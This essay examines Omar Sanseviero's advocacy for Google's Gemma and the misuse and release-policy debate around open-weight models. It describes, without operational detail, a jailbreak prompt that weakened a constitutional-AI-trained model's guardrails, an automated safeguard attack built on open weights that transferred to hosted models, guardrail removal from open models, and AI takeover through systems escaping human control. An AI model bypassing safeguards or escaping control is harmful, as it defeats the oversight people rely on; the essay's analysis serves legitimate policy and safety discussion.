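Transparency is the earlier argument missing from Sanseviero's case for Gemma. The Latent Space interview did cover a tool that helps outsiders study Gemma 3 by analysing the numbers inside it as it processes text. But in 2022 he was concerned with who decides what goes into a model, and Google makes those decisions for Gemma on its own and doesn't publish the training data.

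Much of his approach stayed the same. In the talk he thanked the people who maintain outside tools and said that developers shouldn't have to switch to Google's own software to fine-tune Gemma. In January 2025, soon after his move, he stated as a rule that a company shouldn't compete with its own community. In March 2026 he extended an invitation to Qwen's staff. This was consistent with his years at "the Switzerland" of machine learning, but it also suited Google, since Qwen is Gemma's biggest rival.

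He also kept working with Hugging Face. *The Gemma Challenge and the Case for Agent Collabs*, which he co-wrote with Patiño, Tunstall and colleagues, describes a project in which more than 100 AI agents and people spent six days making Gemma 4 run five times faster. The project closely resembles the collaboration he was recommending in 2022.

### Why the emphasis changed

The obvious explanation is that Google was paying him. That would explain why he recommended Gemini for the hardest tasks and why he stopped praising projects that make decisions about training data in public, since Google doesn't do that for Gemma. His criticism of the old licence is weak evidence of independence, because Google had already replaced the licence when he gave the talk. He didn't make the argument about powerful firms at Google, but he hadn't made it at Hugging Face either.

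A change of job would explain much of the same evidence more innocently. Hugging Face hosts models from many organizations, so he talked about all kinds of models when he worked there. At Google he was responsible for helping developers use particular products, including Gemma, which was the subject of his keynote "Gemma, DeepMind's Family of Open Models."

The I/O interviewer asked him how the move had changed his view of what developers need. He answered that he had "a bias to open models" and that Google was a good place to get them to millions of people through Android and Chrome. For example, Gemini Nano, which comes installed on some Pixel and Samsung phones, is built on Gemma. Putting a model on phones reaches far more people than Hugging Face could, but it doesn't give them the same freedom to examine and change it.

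The models had also improved. In 2024 he was promoting Grok-1, which was far too big for a laptop. In 2026 he could show a model writing code on a phone. This best explains his new emphasis on offline use, though it can't explain why he stopped talking about training data. His employer's interests probably explain that better, but the evidence is only a few talks and interviews, most of them about a product launch.

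Better models also weaken his best argument at Hugging Face for publishing weights, which was that people could change a model to suit themselves. In the I/O interview, one of the Google speakers said that many partners had fine-tuned Gemma 3, whereas people were getting excellent results from Gemma 4 without fine-tuning. Summify reports a similar point from the Latent Space interview, that many partners found Gemma 4 good enough as it was. If fewer people need to change a model, the case for open weights depends more on privacy, working offline, and keeping a model that its developer can't withdraw.

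## What his arguments say about misuse and frontier risk

The privacy, offline use and permanence that make Gemma attractive to a hospital would also suit a criminal. Running the model locally keeps a scammer's drafts as private as a hospital's records, and Google can't revoke either user's copy.

### What he has said about risk

He came closest to discussing misuse in Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), a post he signed with six colleagues. They worked with Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open-weight chat model that followed instructions well but had few guardrails. They wrote that one of its answers showed some potential for misuse: "imagine personalised scam systems".

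The team tried to add guardrails with constitutional AI, a method Anthropic invented. In this method, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written list of principles, and rewrites it. The team fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers and trained it to prefer them to the originals. This model avoided a bad answer on all ten harmful requests, while a comparison model without the extra training did so on five. When the team added a well-known prompt for bypassing safeguards, the model with the extra training avoided a bad answer on five requests and the comparison model on one.

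Ten requests are too few to measure much, and the team called this part of its testing "vibes based". But the method was cheap, and the team found no significant loss of helpfulness. It would suit the post's example of someone building a tutor for children, who doesn't want it to teach them to write scam emails. It wouldn't stop a scammer, who can keep using the original model. The method also lets whoever does the training choose the values. The team pointed out that people can write their own principles, and it trained a sarcastic version in the style of xAI's Grok.

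In his 2022 and 2024 interviews and his 2026 keynote, Sanseviero didn't set out a position on extinction risk, regulation, or when a developer should withhold a model. He may have said more on social media, where he posts often. His work suggests three replies to people who worry about misuse, but he made only one of them himself, when he argued in the joint post for adding safeguards to open models. The other two are inferred from his work.

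### Why open releases worry people

Seger and colleagues stated the objection early, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights, other people can remove its safeguards, and nobody oversees how they use it. Each of these problems would matter less without the others. A company that underestimates the danger of a hosted model can still correct the mistake, but the developer of an open-weight model has to judge the danger correctly before release, including the danger of every version that people might later make from it.

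Misusing a model is also much cheaper than developing one. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but that anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. Some kinds of misuse need very little running time. For example, someone attacking a power grid may need the model to find only one serious flaw in the grid's software.

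In 2023 they thought models were probably not yet capable enough for the most extreme harms, such as helping people make new biological weapons, but they expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that governance still lags behind capabilities, particularly on when and how to release powerful open-weight models. People have published thousands of versions of open models with the guardrails removed, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written in summer 2026, says the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

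The claim that nobody monitors use is slightly too strong. Many people run open-weight models through hosting companies, which could look for misuse. But anyone who wants to avoid being watched can run the model on their own computer, so monitoring would mostly catch careless people.

### Safety tools that work alongside a model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put a separate filter around it. Google released one called ShieldGemma in July 2024, a few months before Sanseviero joined. Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* as part of Google's commitment to responsible AI.

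ShieldGemma is a version of Gemma 2 that checks whether a user's request or a model's answer breaks a written rule supplied with the text. It gives a score *y* to the word "Yes" and a score *n* to "No", and the estimated probability of a violation is e^*y* / (e^*y* + e^*n*). Equal scores give 50%, and a "Yes" score two points higher gives about 88%. The developer chooses the probability at which to block a text. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

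*ShieldGemma* (2024) reports a score that summarises this trade-off across all possible thresholds. ShieldGemma was a good filter for its time, scoring 10.8% higher on public tests than Llama Guard, Meta's equivalent, and 4.3% higher than WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, its successor for images, ShieldGemma 2, is "highly sensitive" to how the developer words the safety rules and may be unpredictable where the language is ambiguous.

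Even a perfect filter would have the same gap as the constitutional AI experiment. A company that hosts a model can filter every request, but someone who downloads Gemma chooses whether to run ShieldGemma as well. Google says in *Safer and Multimodal* that deploying open models responsibly "relies on a whole community effort". That is true, and it works for those in the community who want to be responsible. Tools like ShieldGemma reduce accidental harm by honest developers, which is probably a large share of the everyday harm from AI, but they hardly affect deliberate misuse.

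### Outside scrutiny

In 2022 Sanseviero praised BigScience for letting a large group make decisions about a model. He didn't conclude, about misuse, that open models become safer because more people examine them, though his praise could easily be extended to that argument.

This argument works well for ordinary software. Attackers can often find a flaw whether or not the code is public, so publishing the code helps them little and lets many more people help fix the flaw. The fix is usually complete, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, Seger and colleagues doubt that the same holds for highly capable models. Researchers may not understand why a model misbehaves, their fixes are often partial, and anyone who wants to exploit a flaw can keep the old version. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative because whether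 openness helps attackers or defenders more depends on the model and on what people use it for.

One of their examples supports both sides. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to develop an automatic attack on the models' safeguards. The attack also worked on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so publishing one company's weights exposed weaknesses in other companies' models. But the researchers published their findings, and the companies learned about a flaw that a criminal could have found first.

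Open weights also help people study how models work. Alongside ShieldGemma, Google released Gemma Scope, a set of tools that break down the numbers inside Gemma 2 into patterns a person may be able to interpret. This kind of research could matter for much larger risks than scams. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* weighs the benefit to safety research against the deaths that might follow from publishing models that can help amateurs make weapons. Its main concern is AI takeover, in which systems able to do all human intellectual work escape human control. It argues that open weights can reduce this risk by speeding up safety research and making society more aware of AI.

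That is a better safety argument for openness than any Sanseviero made in his main talks and interviews, but it doesn't show that the public needs every model. Seger and colleagues suggest giving researchers and auditors special access to a model that stays on the developer's servers, which would provide much of the benefit with less risk. The developer may then choose who examines its work, though, and an academic it turns down has no other way to study the model. Open release seems clearly better for a model like Gemma 2, which was far from the most capable of its time. If a model could help someone make a weapon, special access seems better, even if it prevents some good research.

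### Small models and marginal risk

Sanseviero's advice to use Gemini for the hardest tasks was practical, but it also fits a policy of publishing small models and keeping the most capable ones on the company's own servers, which many people would find reassuring.

Whether a release is safe depends on its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, discusses the risks of open models in Tech Brew's *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?* (2024). Scammers can already write convincing emails with dozens of models, so one more adds very little risk. The marginal risk is harder to judge for weapons. The NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, concluded in 2024 that it "remains unclear" how much open models could reveal about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons beyond what people could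 get from closed models and search engines.

The answer also depends on what counts as an existing tool. A hosted model may contain the knowledge needed to do something dangerous but refuse to explain it, and its developer may ban people who keep asking. An open-weight model with the same knowledge adds a lot for those people, even though the hosted model already contained it. The fair comparison is with what a malicious person could actually get from the hosted model.

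Gemma adds little risk beyond what other open-weight models already pose. Someone who wanted to use the most capable model without supervision would probably choose one of the stronger Chinese ones. Google also tests its models for some dangerous abilities. When it released Gemma 3, it checked whether the model's improved science skills made it more useful for creating harmful substances, and reported a low level of risk. Gemma's marginal risk is probably highest where its small size is an advantage, such as running many copies cheaply.

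But comparing each release with the previous ones has a serious flaw. If ten developers each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can honestly report a small marginal risk, although the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. Transformer criticises OpenAI's August 2025 release of its open-weight model gpt-oss on similar grounds. OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones, a standard Transformer calls "a moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

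Low marginal risk is a good reason to let Google publish a particular version of Gemma, but it doesn't show that the next ten versions will be safe. A developer also needs a fixed limit on dangerous abilities, above which it won't publish a model regardless of what its competitors have done.

### What the capability lag buys

Keeping the most capable models closed delays the spread of dangerous abilities but doesn't prevent it. The delay is the capability lag, the time between an ability appearing in the best closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. An estimate from Sanseviero's Latent Space interview puts Gemma about a year and a half behind. If that lag holds, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model in January 2027 will be in Gemma, and so available to everyone, around July 2028, unless Google holds that version back.

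The lag for open-weight models in general is shorter than Gemma's, because the best of them are only some months behind the closed frontier. Transformer puts the difference in performance at about 15%, but that can't be converted into months without knowing how fast both kinds of model are improving. The lag can also differ between abilities. Gemma is further behind on factual knowledge than on coding, so hacking, which depends mostly on writing code, may spread sooner than an ability that depends on obscure facts about biology.

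Defenders have less time to prepare than the lag between closed and open models, because people have to notice the danger first. If open models trail by six months and it takes four months to recognise that a closed model can do something dangerous, defenders have two months left. That may be enough to repair an important piece of software, especially if they can use the closed model to find the software's flaws, but it isn't enough to replace old hospital equipment or develop a vaccine.

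A lag behind the frontier gives people experience with an ability before it spreads. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* says that risks behind the frontier are "increasingly well understood", while those of a frontier model may be unfamiliar. It also grants that an open model is easier to misuse than its closed equivalent and may be impossible to withdraw. Understanding a risk helps only if somebody acts on it, and many of the usual precautions stop working once the weights are public. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* criticises Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on this point, arguing that nearly all the defences he proposed in an essay on AI risk assume that malicious people won't have the weights.

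If phones can soon run models as powerful as Gemini 3 Pro, as forecast in the same interview, small models won't stay harmless for long. A few years from now, a rule that only small models may be open would then allow open models as capable as today's large ones.

The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, calls open weights the mildest of the AI risks. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a frontier laboratory, while its staff are testing a new model or using it carelessly. He may well be right about the first incident, since the most capable models exist there first. But his argument is mainly about accidents with new models, and we can learn little from it about what happens when many strangers get the same abilities a year later.

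### Who should decide on releases

If defences can't be ready in time, the other option is to change the rules for releasing models. California nearly did this in 2024 with SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to make developers of the largest models assess their risks. Hugging Face, where Sanseviero still worked, submitted joint comments on the bill with EleutherAI and Mozilla. Mozilla (2024) later warned of the "serious harms that this bill may do to the open-source ecosystem". These were the organisations' positions, and no evidence links Sanseviero personally to the comments.

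The bill was narrower than that warning suggests. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, according to a defence of the bill included in a California State Assembly committee analysis. Seger and colleagues estimate that the largest Llama 2 model cost at most about a thirtieth of that. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down models they controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener also cited a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning as a response to the open-source community's concerns.

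The critics had a better point about future models. A developer can't predict everything people will do with a derivative, so a duty to assess the risk could discourage it from publishing the weights of a very expensive model. But the duty is meant to discourage publication of a model that could cause a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Hugging Face was among the first to sign *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter of 24 July 2026 defending open-weight models, and Google joined within days (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign, though it said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. The letter's main safety argument, quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), is that closed models are not inherently safe because "they can be breached, misused, or fail"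 in other ways.

This is true. For example, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them within a week. But a stolen closed model is about as hard to control as an open one, so the risk of theft is a better argument for guarding weights carefully than for publishing them. The letter also didn't deal with the dangerous hacking abilities that the industry itself expects, according to Astral Codex Ten.

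*Beyond the Binary* proposes releasing models in tiers, based on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk" rather than ideology or precedent. Most of what Sanseviero has promoted would probably pass. Google could keep releasing Gemma for hospitals, translators and people using it offline on planes, but would withhold a version if tests showed that it gave real help to someone planning a serious attack. Even a model small enough to run on a phone would be judged by its abilities.
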